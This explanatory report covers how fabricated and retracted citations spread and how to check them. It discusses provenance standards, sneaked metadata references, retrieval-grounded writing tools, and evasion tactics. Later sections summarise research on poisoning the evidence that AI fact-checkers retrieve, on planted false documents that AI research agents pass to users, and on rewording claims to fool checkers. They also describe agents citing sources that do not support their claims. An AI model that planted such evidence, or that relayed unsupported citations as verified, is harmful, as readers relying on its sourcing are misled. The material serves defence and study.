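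Chatbots may repeat retracted findings for a similar reason. The same researchers looked for 145 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, and found no mention of the retraction for 115 of them. A model trained on peS2o would learn most of these findings without learning that the journal had withdrawn them.

Retracted papers are also cited outside journals. Retraction Watch reported that just over 400 US patents cite them. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) matched the DOIs in Retraction Watch's database with Crossref's log of Wikipedia pages that link to DOIs. Wikipedia's editors, or any platform that stores its users' links, could run the same comparison regularly, though it would miss citations without a valid DOI.

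The databases also differ on which articles are retracted. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a user of the reference manager Zotero describes an article that its publisher had marked as retracted at Crossref on 1 December 2025. Four months later Zotero still showed no warning, apparently because it relied on Retraction Watch's list. On Crossref's forum in 2026, users asked about retractions that publishers had never passed on, and asked whether a publisher had marked 18 articles as retracted by mistake. Before reporting that a source is retracted, a newsroom should read the publisher's notice.

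The notice also matters because it gives the reason for the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* sorted the reasons given for more than 12,000 retractions, many of which had more than one. Errors or unreliable results appeared in 27%, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%. A plagiarised finding may still be correct, and the checker can look for the original.

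A paper without a retraction notice may still be unsound. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found that Elsevier had retracted about 4 of every 10,000 publications and Hindawi about 320. That gap must partly reflect how many bad papers each publisher accepted and partly how hard each looked for them afterwards. Publishers also differ widely in how long they take to retract, and a recent paper has had little time to be retracted.

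### Signed photographs and marked text

Public arguments often rely on photographs and screenshots, which have no DOI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes a standard for attaching signed records, called content credentials, to such files. A camera that follows the standard computes a digital fingerprint of the image when it takes the picture, adds details of the capture and signs the result. Anyone can later recompute the fingerprint, which will differ from the signed one if someone has altered the image. An editing program that follows the standard adds its own signed record of the changes.

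Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* shows the limits of tracing where a source came from. As of December 2026, it covers still images but not video. It tests whether the camera was pointed at a three-dimensional subject, because a photograph of a fake picture on a screen would still get a valid signature. Similarly, a signed photograph of a printed report shows that a camera captured those pages, but not that the report's references are real.

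Adoption is hard to measure because no register lists the signed files. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (Kodera, 2026), a Japanese report on a media provenance summit in Tokyo, describes broadcasters who cannot send the credentials over the air with their programmes. In Kodera's view, people first hoped the standard would expose fakes, but now that AI can generate realistic video, its main use is to let an organisation prove its own footage is genuine.

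A missing credential is therefore not evidence of forgery, and some people also have good reason to leave it out. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) relays a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker enters her name and email address while setting up editing software that supports C2PA. When she later sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, the file may identify her. A newsroom that insisted on credentials could lose such sources.

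Text can also be watermarked. Masnick notes that Anthropic now watermarks text its models generate, because of EU rules on AI transparency. A watermark can help show that a model produced some of the wording, but not that the sources are fabricated, since people also use models to translate and polish arguments whose sources are sound. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) argue in *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem*, an opinion piece for television engineers, that provenance adds transparency and accountability but people still have to decide what to believe.

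### References that exist only in the metadata

Publishers usually send Crossref the reference list of each article they register, and other databases use these lists to count citations. Because Crossref doesn't compare the lists with the articles, a publisher can add references that an article doesn't contain. Besançon and colleagues call these "sneaked references".

Researchers noticed the practice when an article that had been online for less than two months had 107 citations but only 62 downloads. Most of the citations came from three journals published by Technoscience Academy. One article in those journals has seven references in print, but its Crossref record had 47, including 40 added references on unrelated subjects. Dimensions, a database that uses Crossref's records, listed 13 of the added references and none of the real ones.

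Across the three journals, at least 5,978 of the 65,836 references registered at Crossref (9%) were sneaked, and they mainly benefited two authors. The figure is a minimum because the researchers compared only the lengths of the reference lists, which would miss a false reference that replaced a real one. The journals were selected because they looked suspicious, so the 9% rate does not represent publishing in general.

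A later study, *Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025), found 80,205 sneaked references in another journal's records, all citing the journal itself. One article gained 6,059 false citations, and OpenAlex and Dimensions counted about 1,800 and 1,700 citations for it. The researchers tried two detection methods. One compared the last entry in the registered list with the last entry in the PDF, and the other searched the PDF's text for every registered reference. The two methods agreed on 93% of the articles.

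Both methods worked on one journal. But when the researchers compared the lengths of reference lists in 47 million documents, about 4.2 million seemed to have extra registered references, which is far too many to be believable. The count was inflated because the software that reads PDFs often misses references and had not been run on supplementary files. İlter's first audit failed for much the same reason.

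Sneaked references do not prove fraud either. A journal of laser dentistry registered 155 references for each article by adding the same leftover entries to the real list. Besançon and colleagues think this was probably a mistake. Even for the 80,205 references, they could not rule out a technical fault.

These additions cite real works, so an existence check will not flag them. They can mislead a checker who uses citation counts to judge how seriously researchers take a source, since thousands of those citations may appear in no article. They can also mislead anyone who audits registered reference lists instead of the documents themselves. Zhao and colleagues took SSRN's lists from Crossref because the full papers are not public. Besançon and colleagues found that SSRN had registered about 110,000 duplicate references, more than any other journal or platform. Duplicates are a much smaller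 fault, and SSRN registers a great many papers, but the duplicates are a reason for caution about the high rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated there.

### Entries with no work behind them

Google Scholar builds part of its index from the reference lists of the papers it scans. If a paper cites a work that Scholar cannot find, Scholar may create an entry for it and label it as a citation. This is useful for old books and theses that nobody has put online. But a fabricated reference can also get an entry as soon as one paper cites it.

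Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", listed as a paper on getting round chatbots' safety rules. The entry names three authors and the proceedings of a 2024 conference, but the proceedings contain no such paper and nothing else by those authors. The researchers could find no similar title. At least two later papers cite the supposed paper. According to Zhao and colleagues, references that match only entries of this kind have become much more common since 2024 in all four collections they audited.

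A citation record for a paper that can't be found does not prove that the paper was fabricated. Xu and colleagues traced a supposed 2018 paper on detecting tampered computer chips that appears only in Scholar's citation records. Its volume and page numbers don't match the journal's, and the journal's archive doesn't contain it. But the same group of researchers has cited it repeatedly, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it may be an internal or restricted paper.

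Indexes also pass on errors about real works. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar listed a 2019 OpenAI report without its first author, Alex Ray. They also found that a wrong arXiv number had spread to hundreds of citations. One of the wrong titles that Xu and colleagues traced, for a paper on the AugMix method, has been cited 220 times.

### The circular check

Suppose a chatbot invents a paper and an author cites it in a preprint. Google Scholar indexes the preprint and creates an entry for the invented paper. A second author finds the entry, assumes the paper exists and cites it too. An editor then checks the second author's reference in Google Scholar and finds an exact match for the title, authors and year, because the entry was made from the same invented reference.

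Several citations to a source don't show that it exists, because each new author may have copied the reference from the last. Zhao and colleagues' rule of accepting any title that several papers have cited suits an audit that aims for a minimum estimate, but an editor who used it to approve references would approve more fabrications each year. The Lancet audit may have missed some fabrications for the same reason, if it counted Google Scholar entries made from other papers' reference lists as matches.

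To avoid circular confirmation, the checker needs evidence that does not come from someone else's reference list, such as the publisher's page, the full text or a library that holds the book. A tool that searches several indexes should record what each match is based on, and should treat an entry known only from citations as "not found" until it has searched further. Two indexes that copied the entry from the same paper count as one piece of evidence.

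The date of the supposed work helps a checker decide how much further to look. A 1987 thesis that historians have cited since the 1990s probably exists, even if no website has it. A 2024 conference paper should appear in the conference's online proceedings, and if the only trace of it is in two preprints from 2025, it is probably fabricated. The index cannot show whether someone planted the entry.

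Sakai and colleagues warn that AI research agents now collect references directly from these databases. An agent can pick up a false entry from Google Scholar without inventing anything itself, and the reference will then pass any check against Google Scholar.

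## Making writing tools cite only what they retrieved

Invented references usually arise when a language model generates the authors, title and journal itself. Developers can instead have the model write from documents the tool has fetched and cite only those. This method, called retrieval grounding, prevents many bad citations that someone would otherwise have to catch.

### From search result to reference

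Suppose a resident asks a grounded tool for a letter to the council about lower speed limits. The tool searches an index or the web and opens the most promising results. It cuts each document into passages and gives every passage a code, such as K7. It stores each code in a separate table, along with the document's title, authors, date and address, which it takes from the index or the page.

The model receives the passages with their codes and writes the letter from them. It might write that child injuries fell by 40% in one city and put K7 after the claim. An ordinary program with no AI then looks up every code in the table. If the model has written K9 but the tool never issued that code, the program deletes it or sends the sentence back for rewriting. Finally, the program replaces each remaining code with its stored reference.

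The librarian who blogs as aarontay describes such a design in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* and argues that it virtually eliminates invented references because the model never writes the bibliographic details. Checking the codes is also far more reliable than checking whether the references in a finished text exist. The program only has to look for each code in the table, so it needs no similarity threshold and doesn't depend on which works an index holds.

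Developers still have to decide which codes the model may cite. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents (programs that let a model search and read over many steps), search results have codes too, but the agent may cite only pages it has successfully opened. A search result may show little more than a title and a line of text, so a model that cited one would be citing a work it had hardly read. The agent must also mark the exact words that each source supports.

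### Search alone is not grounding

Many tools search the web but still let the model write the reference. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", into full references. With web search alone, 28% of the references were perfect. The share rose to 47% when the model could search DBLP, the computer science index, but typed the entries itself, and to 83% when software copied the entries straight from DBLP into the file.

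With web search alone, about 7% of the references contained false details. For example, the model changed the unfamiliar name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers. Neither DBLP method produced any false details. But under all three methods the model chose the wrong paper 15% to 19% of the time, often because the description fitted several papers, and the software then copied the wrong paper's details accurately. Szeider drew all 104 papers from DBLP, so the method would do worse on sources that no index holds.

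Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, set an easier task. They gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full reference. The models invented only 1.8% of the details, but just 51% of the references were entirely correct, mainly because the models left details out. They got 93% of the details right for much-cited older papers, compared with 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The models were evidently still relying on memory, even though they could have copied the details from a web page.

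Database records helped here too. When a program fetched the record for each paper and the model revised its entry to match, 78% of the references were entirely correct. Ordinary users would probably get a lower share, because the program appears to have looked up each paper by the address or DOI in the researchers' files, which users may not have.

Web addresses are more relevant to public debate, where many sources have no DOI. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the addresses cited by ten systems, most of them from 2025. They counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine had no copy of it. By that measure, 3% to 13% were invented. The researchers call this a lower bound, but the archive misses many real pages, and any of those that had gone offline would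 be wrongly counted as invented.

Research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for simpler search tools. Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only addresses it has visited, though they could not examine how either system works internally.

They also gave newer models a tool that reports whether a web address works. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two main models. But GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, for up to 14 rounds. A buyer should ask whether software removes a failed citation or only warns the model about it.

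### Real papers that don't support the claim

The code check can't show whether the model has read the passage correctly. If K7 reports a 40% fall in injuries in one city and the model writes that lower limits cut injuries by 40% everywhere, the code is still valid and the reference is accurate. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) handles this by checking in layers. A claim passes the first layer if the cited document was retrieved and is on the right topic, even if the claim is wrong.

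Misreading can also happen before the writing starts. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which one program plans, several others read sources and write short notes, and a final program writes the report from the notes and a list of verified addresses. If a note misstates a source, the final program can repeat the error and attach a working link.

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, measured how often AI agents cite real works that don't support their claims. Three models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, answered unsolved biomedical questions with the help of ten research databases. Jeong first tested whether each identifier they cited led to a real record. After correcting for lookups that failed because a server was overloaded, Jeong found that about 35 of 4,863 identifiers (0.7%) were invented. About 15% of GLM-5.1's identifiers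 led to no real record, a much higher share than for the other two models. Most of those were clinical trial numbers it had supplied from memory.

An AI judge then read the title and abstract of the cited work for 4,649 of the real citations.

| Verdict | Share of real citations |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 37.4% |
| Supports part of it | 46.7% |
| Doesn't support it ("wrong paper") | 15.9% |

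Jeong calls the last group "wrong-paper" citations, but the AI judge checked only whether the work supported the claim, so some may be relevant papers that the model misread. With a second AI judge, from a different developer, the share was 10.6%. Using the full text instead of the abstract made little difference in a sample of 149. People without medical training who checked some of the verdicts found fewer wrong papers than the AI judges did, and no medical expert has yet reviewed the verdicts. The share is therefore probably between a tenth and a sixth, and possibly lower.

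Baethge and Jergas estimate that about 8% of citations in medical journal articles contain major errors. The agents cite wrong papers more often than that, but the gap is much larger for partly supported claims, at 47% compared with about 9% for minor errors in the journals. Some of that gap must come from stricter grading, since AI judges tend to reject sound citations.

In one of Jeong's examples, an agent wrote that a vaccine's efficacy had remained at about 91% and cited an identifier that led to an eye study with no mention of vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the agent had named the right trial in its text. A code check would have caught this if the agent had never opened the eye study, because the study would not have been in the table. Jeong's agents could type any identifier, and they often answered without using a database. DeepSeek-V4 did so on 31% of the main set of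 questions, and on a harder set DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 each did so more than 60% of the time. Strict grounding would have left those answers with no citations. Nobody has measured how many citations to the wrong paper it would have prevented, but it would do little about the claims that went further than their sources.

### Support falls as the research gets longer

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cited but Not Verified* that agents that read more cited worse. They had 14 models write research reports with links, fetched every linked page and used an AI judge to decide whether it supported the claim. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

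They then varied how many tool calls (searches or page visits) two of the models could make for each report. The table shows the share of claims that the linked page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The links worked and stayed on topic at least 92% of the time at every depth, so a reader who only clicked on them would not have noticed the decline.

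The study's summary gives an average fall of "approximately 42%", and Leung and colleagues, from the same team, repeat it. This figure averages two falls in percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to their starting levels, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its support and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%. Neither model's fall was close to 42%, so it is better to quote the two results separately.

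The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Some of the samples seem small. For example, the results for Claude Opus 4.6 at ten calls are consistent with a sample of only 39 claims. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. When a passage had one link at the end, the program tested every unlinked sentence before it against that link, including sentences the model may not have meant to attribute to the source. If longer research produced longer passages, this method would exaggerate the decline.

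Onweller and colleagues think that a model given many sources confuses which one contained which fact. If so, a tool should show the model more of each source and use fewer sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) supports the first half of that advice. It tested an agent whose model was small enough to run on a laptop, and the agent's claims were better supported when the tool showed it more of each source. This took only about 235 extra tokens (word fragments). Support levelled off near 58%, and was almost the same whether the agent found the sources itself or was given the right ones.

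A tool can also make misreadings easier to catch. Onweller and colleagues mention a feature Anthropic offers developers that returns the exact passage in the source document behind each citation. A reader can then compare the sentence with that passage instead of searching a 60-page report. The developer can also automatically check whether the passage supports the sentence before the user sees the text, although aarontay warns that no such check is foolproof.

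### Will better tools end the problem?

Invented references would probably become rare if every writer used a tool that cites only what it retrieved. Naser recounts an early test in which GPT-3.5, working from memory, invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. According to aarontay, a 2023 thesis found that even early academic search tools, such as Elicit and Scopus AI, did not fabricate references. Jeong's agents invented fewer than 1% of their identifiers without a code check.

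Unmatched references in published work rose as AI search and research agents spread. Zhao and colleagues found the steepest rise from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, and saw "no signs of plateauing" by the end of their data in August 2025. They suggest that AI search and research agents may have contributed by automating the search for citations. The Lancet audit found a further rise in early 2026.

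A rising total of invented references doesn't show that the tools were failing, because the total also depends on how many people use them. If a tool invents half as many references per user as before and three times as many people use it, the total still rises by half. Papers published in early 2026 were mostly written in 2025 or earlier, so neither audit can show how the tools of late 2026 perform. But better tools alone had clearly not solved the problem in the first three years.

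One reason is that many writers don't use the better tools. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, mostly in computing. The 75 who used AI in their work all used general chatbots, and only six used academic search tools. When an AI tool gave them a reference with a broken link, 45 of the 75 said they would assume the work existed and look for it themselves, 24 would discard it, and two would keep the reference and delete the DOI. People who write to their council are probably even less likely to have heard of specialist search tools.

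Switching on a chatbot's search function is not enough either. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, models invented 53% of references without search and 55% with search and step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5's rate rose from 43% to 59%. The experiment used an outside search service, and the developers' own search tools may do better. When asked whether each of 100 references was real, the same models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The newer models that Kim and colleagues tested were much better at this.

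These failures are also still reaching the public. In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* that the consultancy had published invented material. In November, a senior British prosecutor was found to have cited a court case that did not exist. The Guardian, quoted by guestposter (2026) in the Irish blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". People may reasonably assume that a search engine's answer comes from a source it found.

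Even a tool that retrieves its sources can pick up an invented paper if it searches the open web. The blogger aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT about an invented paper that had 43 citations on Google Scholar. The chatbot confirmed that the paper existed and pointed to a page in another journal that only cited it. A code check would pass that page because it is real and the tool fetched it. The invented paper would then appear in the text as something the page mentions, with a valid reference beside it. Someone could also plant such a page deliberately.

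Tools that search only a curated database avoid most of this, but few databases cover the news stories and local reports that people cite in public arguments. An agency could build a small collection for one consultation, made up of its own reports, the studies behind them and any evidence others submit. A tool that cited only that collection would help residents write well-sourced comments, but it would also steer them towards evidence the agency had chosen, so the agency would have to let people add documents and cite sources from outside the collection.

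Nobody has to use a tool that cites only what it retrieved. Models that run on a home computer will write references from memory at almost no cost, and a writer who has already decided what the evidence should say may find a grounded tool less useful. If a grounded tool finds no study that backs a claim, it should leave the claim without a source, whereas an ungrounded chatbot will often supply one. The writer can also add a false reference to a grounded draft by hand, and the recipient can't tell from the finished letter which tool produced it.

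Grounding is therefore most useful where an organisation controls the writing. The South African communications department could have required it for its draft policy, and a newsroom or consultancy can require it of its staff. Before buying a tool, the organisation should ask the vendor to show what happens when the model cites a code that doesn't exist, and whether the tool keeps the passage behind each claim. It should also run the finished document through an existence check, because people paste in references from elsewhere afterwards. The organisation still has to do all the checking itself for letters and posts from outside.

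## How deliberate fabricators get past the checks

Some people who send letters and posts to an organisation will know that it checks references and will prepare for it. Most of the fabricated references that researchers have counted so far don't look like the work of people who prepare this way.

### Carelessness and intent

A deliberate fabricator knows that the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, while a careless writer passes on a false reference unknowingly, usually because a chatbot supplied it. Both can produce the same entry in a reference list, so auditors look for patterns across many papers.

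Most of the patterns suggest carelessness. The Lancet audit found fabricated references in 2,810 papers, of which 2,564 (91%) had one or two and 246 had at least three, according to CIDRAP. Ansari found a similar split at NeurIPS, where 92% of the affected papers had one or two and the rest had 4 to 13. Authors who let a chatbot fill a few gaps in their reference lists would produce this result.

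The names in the false references also suggest carelessness. Someone who invents references to raise a citation count would credit themselves or a client. Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers named in false references had published 69% more than those named in comparable genuine ones. Prominent names are common in a language model's training text, so a model would tend to produce them. The researchers who cited the false references were mostly inexperienced. On arXiv they had 62% fewer earlier publications than comparable authors, and they were probably less able to spot a wrong title.

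A low number of false references in a paper is weak evidence that they were not deliberate. Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025 that shared two core authors, covered subjects from gene-editing diagnostics to gut microbes, and contained 15 fabricated references in total. They saw this as consistent with a paper mill, but anyone who only counted the false references in each paper would class most of the 11 as careless. In one paper in a cancer journal, 18 of the 30 references that the audit could check were invented, each fitted to a narrow surgical topic and credited to real urologists. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers said their analysis could not determine the cause.

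The form of a false reference doesn't reveal intent either, although Ansari describes the NeurIPS references as combining several "deception strategies".

These audits are also limited because they look only for works that don't exist. A fabricator who expects a check will avoid citing such works, so nobody knows how common deliberate evasion is.

### Five evasions

The table sorts deliberate evasion by the check it gets past.

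| Evasion | What it gets past | Cost to the fabricator | Best available defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite a real work that doesn't support the claim | Existence check | One search | Support check |
| Create the source | Existence check, and often the support check | Hours, or far more for a convincing institution | Provenance |
| Plant false evidence where a checking program will find it | Programs that search for evidence | Under $60 in one demonstration | Filtering, and a check on who published the evidence |
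| Word the claim awkwardly | Programs that judge claims | Several rounds of chatbot use | Restating the claim plainly before judging it |
| Send more than anyone can review | The people who follow up flags | Almost nothing per letter | Random sampling |

### Citing real works that don't support the claim

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* ranks miscitation, including selective quotation, as the hardest of three kinds of AI fabrication to detect. It is also the easiest way for a fabricator to get past the checks, since any real work on roughly the right subject will pass an existence check.

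The remedy is to check that the cited passage supports the claim, but a determined writer can make the passage hard to obtain or find by citing an expensive book or a 400-page report with no page number. Asking the writer to quote the passage, as Wiki Education does, shifts the work of finding it back to the writer.

A cruder kind of fabricated reference pairs a working DOI with a false title and authors. Kim and colleagues included such references in their benchmark, along with conference names chosen to resemble real ones, to see which tools would miss them. Comparing the cited title with the one registered for the DOI exposes the false titles.

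### An invented disease

A fabricator who creates the source can make it contain exactly what the claim needs, so it may pass the support check as well as the existence check. The best-documented case is an experiment described in Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*, in which a team led by Osmanovic Thunström, of the Swedish research organisation Chalmers Industriteknik, made up a disease called bixonimania. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts appeared on 15 March 2024, followed by two preprints, each with a DOI, on 26 April and 6 May.

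The team left plenty of clues. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy from *Star Trek*. Even so, chatbots began to describe the disease as real, and an article in the medical journal *Cureus* cited the preprints. The journal retracted the article after *Nature* asked about it. The newsletter AI Central points out that nobody had caught the error earlier. The preprint server has since removed both papers.

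These references in the *Cureus* article would have passed an existence check because the preprints were real documents with real identifiers. Anyone who opened them would probably have noticed the jokes, but a fabricator would leave those out. Without them, a checker would have to notice that the lead author had no other work and that every mention of the disease led back to the same four texts.

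### Institutes and journalists who don't exist

Influence campaigns have even created the publisher. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation* quotes the institute describing itself as a publisher of original research that operates in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that researchers the institute listed as affiliated said they were not. The operators also filled its website with academic papers taken from elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. Anyone checking one of those papers would find a genuine work, but emailing one of the listed researchers would expose the institute.

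A second Russian operation, which OpenAI described in October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, would have been harder to expose. It ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been their own research, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Anyone who emailed these researchers would have received an honest reply from a real person.

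The same report covers an Iranian campaign that relied on the credibility of existing publishers. Its operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real media outlets published under the names of nonexistent journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). A letter that cited one of these articles would pass an existence check. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports the conclusion of OpenAI's investigators that stories placed in established outlets appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. All these attributions rest on OpenAI's own investigation of its users.

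### Planting evidence for a checking program

Some programs check a claim by searching a collection of texts and judging the claim against what they find. A fabricator who can add to the collection may be able to change the verdict. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, tested this on two sets of political and news claims with known verdicts. For each claim in the program's training data, a language model wrote five fluent sentences pointing to the wrong verdict. These sentences made up only 3.1% of one evidence collection and 7.4% of the other, but in the worst case they filled 35% of the program's search results.

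The table shows the program's F1 score, averaged over five runs, before contamination, after contamination, and with a filter the researchers designed. Each set of claims has two rows, one for each search model they tried.

| Claims | Clean evidence | Contaminated | Contaminated, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, three possible verdicts | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| LIAR-RAW, six possible verdicts | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
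| | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The filter, called GLAD, fetches 20 sentences and discards the ten that least resemble the others in meaning and vocabulary. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences and did no measurable harm when the evidence was clean. An older filter, whose developers reported 94% detection against clumsier planted text, removed only 27% to 38%.

The score halved on the six-verdict claims, but the program was poor at those even with clean evidence. On the three-verdict claims, the drop was about the size of the variation between runs. More importantly, Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the evidence the program learned from, and it searched clean evidence when they tested it. The results therefore apply to someone who trains a checker on web text, and are weak evidence about a newsroom whose finished tool comes across a planted page. For that situation, Qazi and colleagues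 cite an earlier experiment in which five planted passages per question misled GPT-4 at least 90% of the time.

The people who planted the sentences didn't know about the filter, and Qazi and colleagues regard a test against attackers who do as the most pressing one still to run. The filter also treats whatever most of the evidence agrees on as genuine, which is a problem in cases like bixonimania, where nearly all the evidence was planted.

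Planting false evidence can be cheap. Qazi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration that anyone could get false content into widely used datasets, including copies of Wikipedia, for less than $60.

### Warning a program about a false document

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) tested whether AI models acting as research agents would include a false document from a search in their summary for the user. The 60 invented cases covered six subjects, including health, politics and fake charities. On average, the 19 models listed in the results included 88% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, 62%, rejecting all ten health documents but accepting all ten charity appeals.

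Schlichtkrull then gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. The average share they passed on fell to 39% with the refutation, but to 15% with the note about the source and 5% with both.

These are best-case results, because Schlichtkrull prepared an accurate refutation and source note for each case. A working system would have to find them, and Schlichtkrull puts the accuracy of leading automated fact-checkers on real claims at 60% to 65%. For a source planted last week, neither may exist yet. Every document in the test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, passed along 3% of documents when given a refutation and none when given a source note, but the test can't show whether it can tell false documents from true ones or just rejects most documents. The models tested date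 from 2025 or earlier.

### Wording a claim so that a program misjudges it

A fabricator can reword a claim without altering the evidence. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI programs to reword 1,642 real claims, about half of them true, without changing the facts. Some rewordings led the fact-checking program's search towards poor evidence. Others made the sentence harder to follow, or turned a simple claim into one that needed several steps to verify. The AI programs tested each version on a stand-in fact-checker and revised it for up to ten rounds. A separate program rejected versions whose meaning had changed, and people reviewed the borderline cases.

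Ou and colleagues then tried the reworded claims on three fact-checking systems that use language models and web search.

| System | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy on reworded claims |
|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% |

LEMMA and DEFAME did hardly better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. The rewording fooled the systems 19% to 31% of the time, while simpler tricks, such as misspellings and look-alike characters, fooled them at most 12% of the time. Some of the errors were true claims judged false, which wouldn't help a fabricator.

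Ou and colleagues tested no defences, but they propose training the systems on reworded claims, and checking how a system interpreted a claim and what it searched for before accepting its verdict. He and colleagues isolate the claim and restate it plainly, which might also undo much of the rewording, though nobody has tested this against deliberate attempts to evade the checks.

A support check should be less vulnerable than these systems because the reference names the source, so the program doesn't have to search the web for evidence. Convoluted sentences could still mislead the judge, but they also make an argument less persuasive to people, which matters to a fabricator who wants to win a public debate.

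### Sending too much to review

Even a good check fails if nobody has time to follow up its flags. No experiment has measured overload as a deliberate tactic, but arXiv is an example of how volume alone can get false references past a competent filter. By August 2025, false references were 4.5 times as common in the manuscripts its moderators rejected as in those they accepted. Most still got through, because the moderators accepted far more manuscripts than they rejected. Zhao and colleagues note that the moderators don't set out to audit reference lists.

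Random sampling works against overload because it doesn't depend on how many letters arrive. If a share *s* of all references is fabricated, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If 5% of references are fabricated, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, whether the inbox holds 10,000 references or a million. A fabricator can lower that chance by adding sound references. If only 0.5% are fabricated, the checker needs a sample of about 600 for the same chance, but the letters then contain very little false evidence. A sample can show that an inbox contains fabricated references, but not which letters outside the sample contain them.

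### Whether checking still raises the cost

One argument for checking citations is that it makes fabrication harder, even though determined people can still evade the checks. A fabricator has to build a credible source for the title to lead to, rather than just type a title.

A fabricator can pass an existence check by citing a loosely relevant real work, which is easier than creating a fake one. They need a document that supports the claim only when someone also checks whether it does.

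Building such a document used to be a serious obstacle, but a language model can now write a 20-page report in minutes and build a website for it. Osmanovic Thunström's four texts were enough in 2024, even though the team had tried to make them unconvincing. Any number of letters can also cite the same source. If a fabricator spends eight hours on a fake institute and its first report, and 10,000 letters cite it, that is about three seconds of work per letter, hardly more than a model needs to write an invented reference.

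Reusing a source has a drawback for the fabricator, though, because the checker then has only one source to examine. A person can spend an afternoon on that report, and if it turns out to be planted, all the letters that cite it lose their support. Forcing fabricators to build sources therefore helps even when building them is easy.

A credible history is harder to fabricate than text. A report written today can carry a 2019 date, but its DOI record or earliest web archive capture may show that it is newer. The false institutes also suggest that text alone isn't enough to appear credible. Although ChatGPT could have written reports for both, the Burke Institute's operators took the names and papers of real scholars, and the Social Research Center's operators hired people.

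Fabricators can also exploit a real publication's history by imitating a journal's website or placing an article in an established outlet. Both take more work than generating a page, and an outlet's editor has to accept the article. A checker can't do much about an editor's mistake, but can still check whether the article's author exists and what evidence the article cites.

When a letter rests on one unfamiliar report, the most useful questions are when the report first appeared, who had heard of its authors before then, and whether anyone independent of them has found the same thing. A genuine report from a new organisation may do badly on all three, so a bad result is a reason to ask the authors for their data before calling the report a plant.

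## Deciding where to check and what a flag leads to

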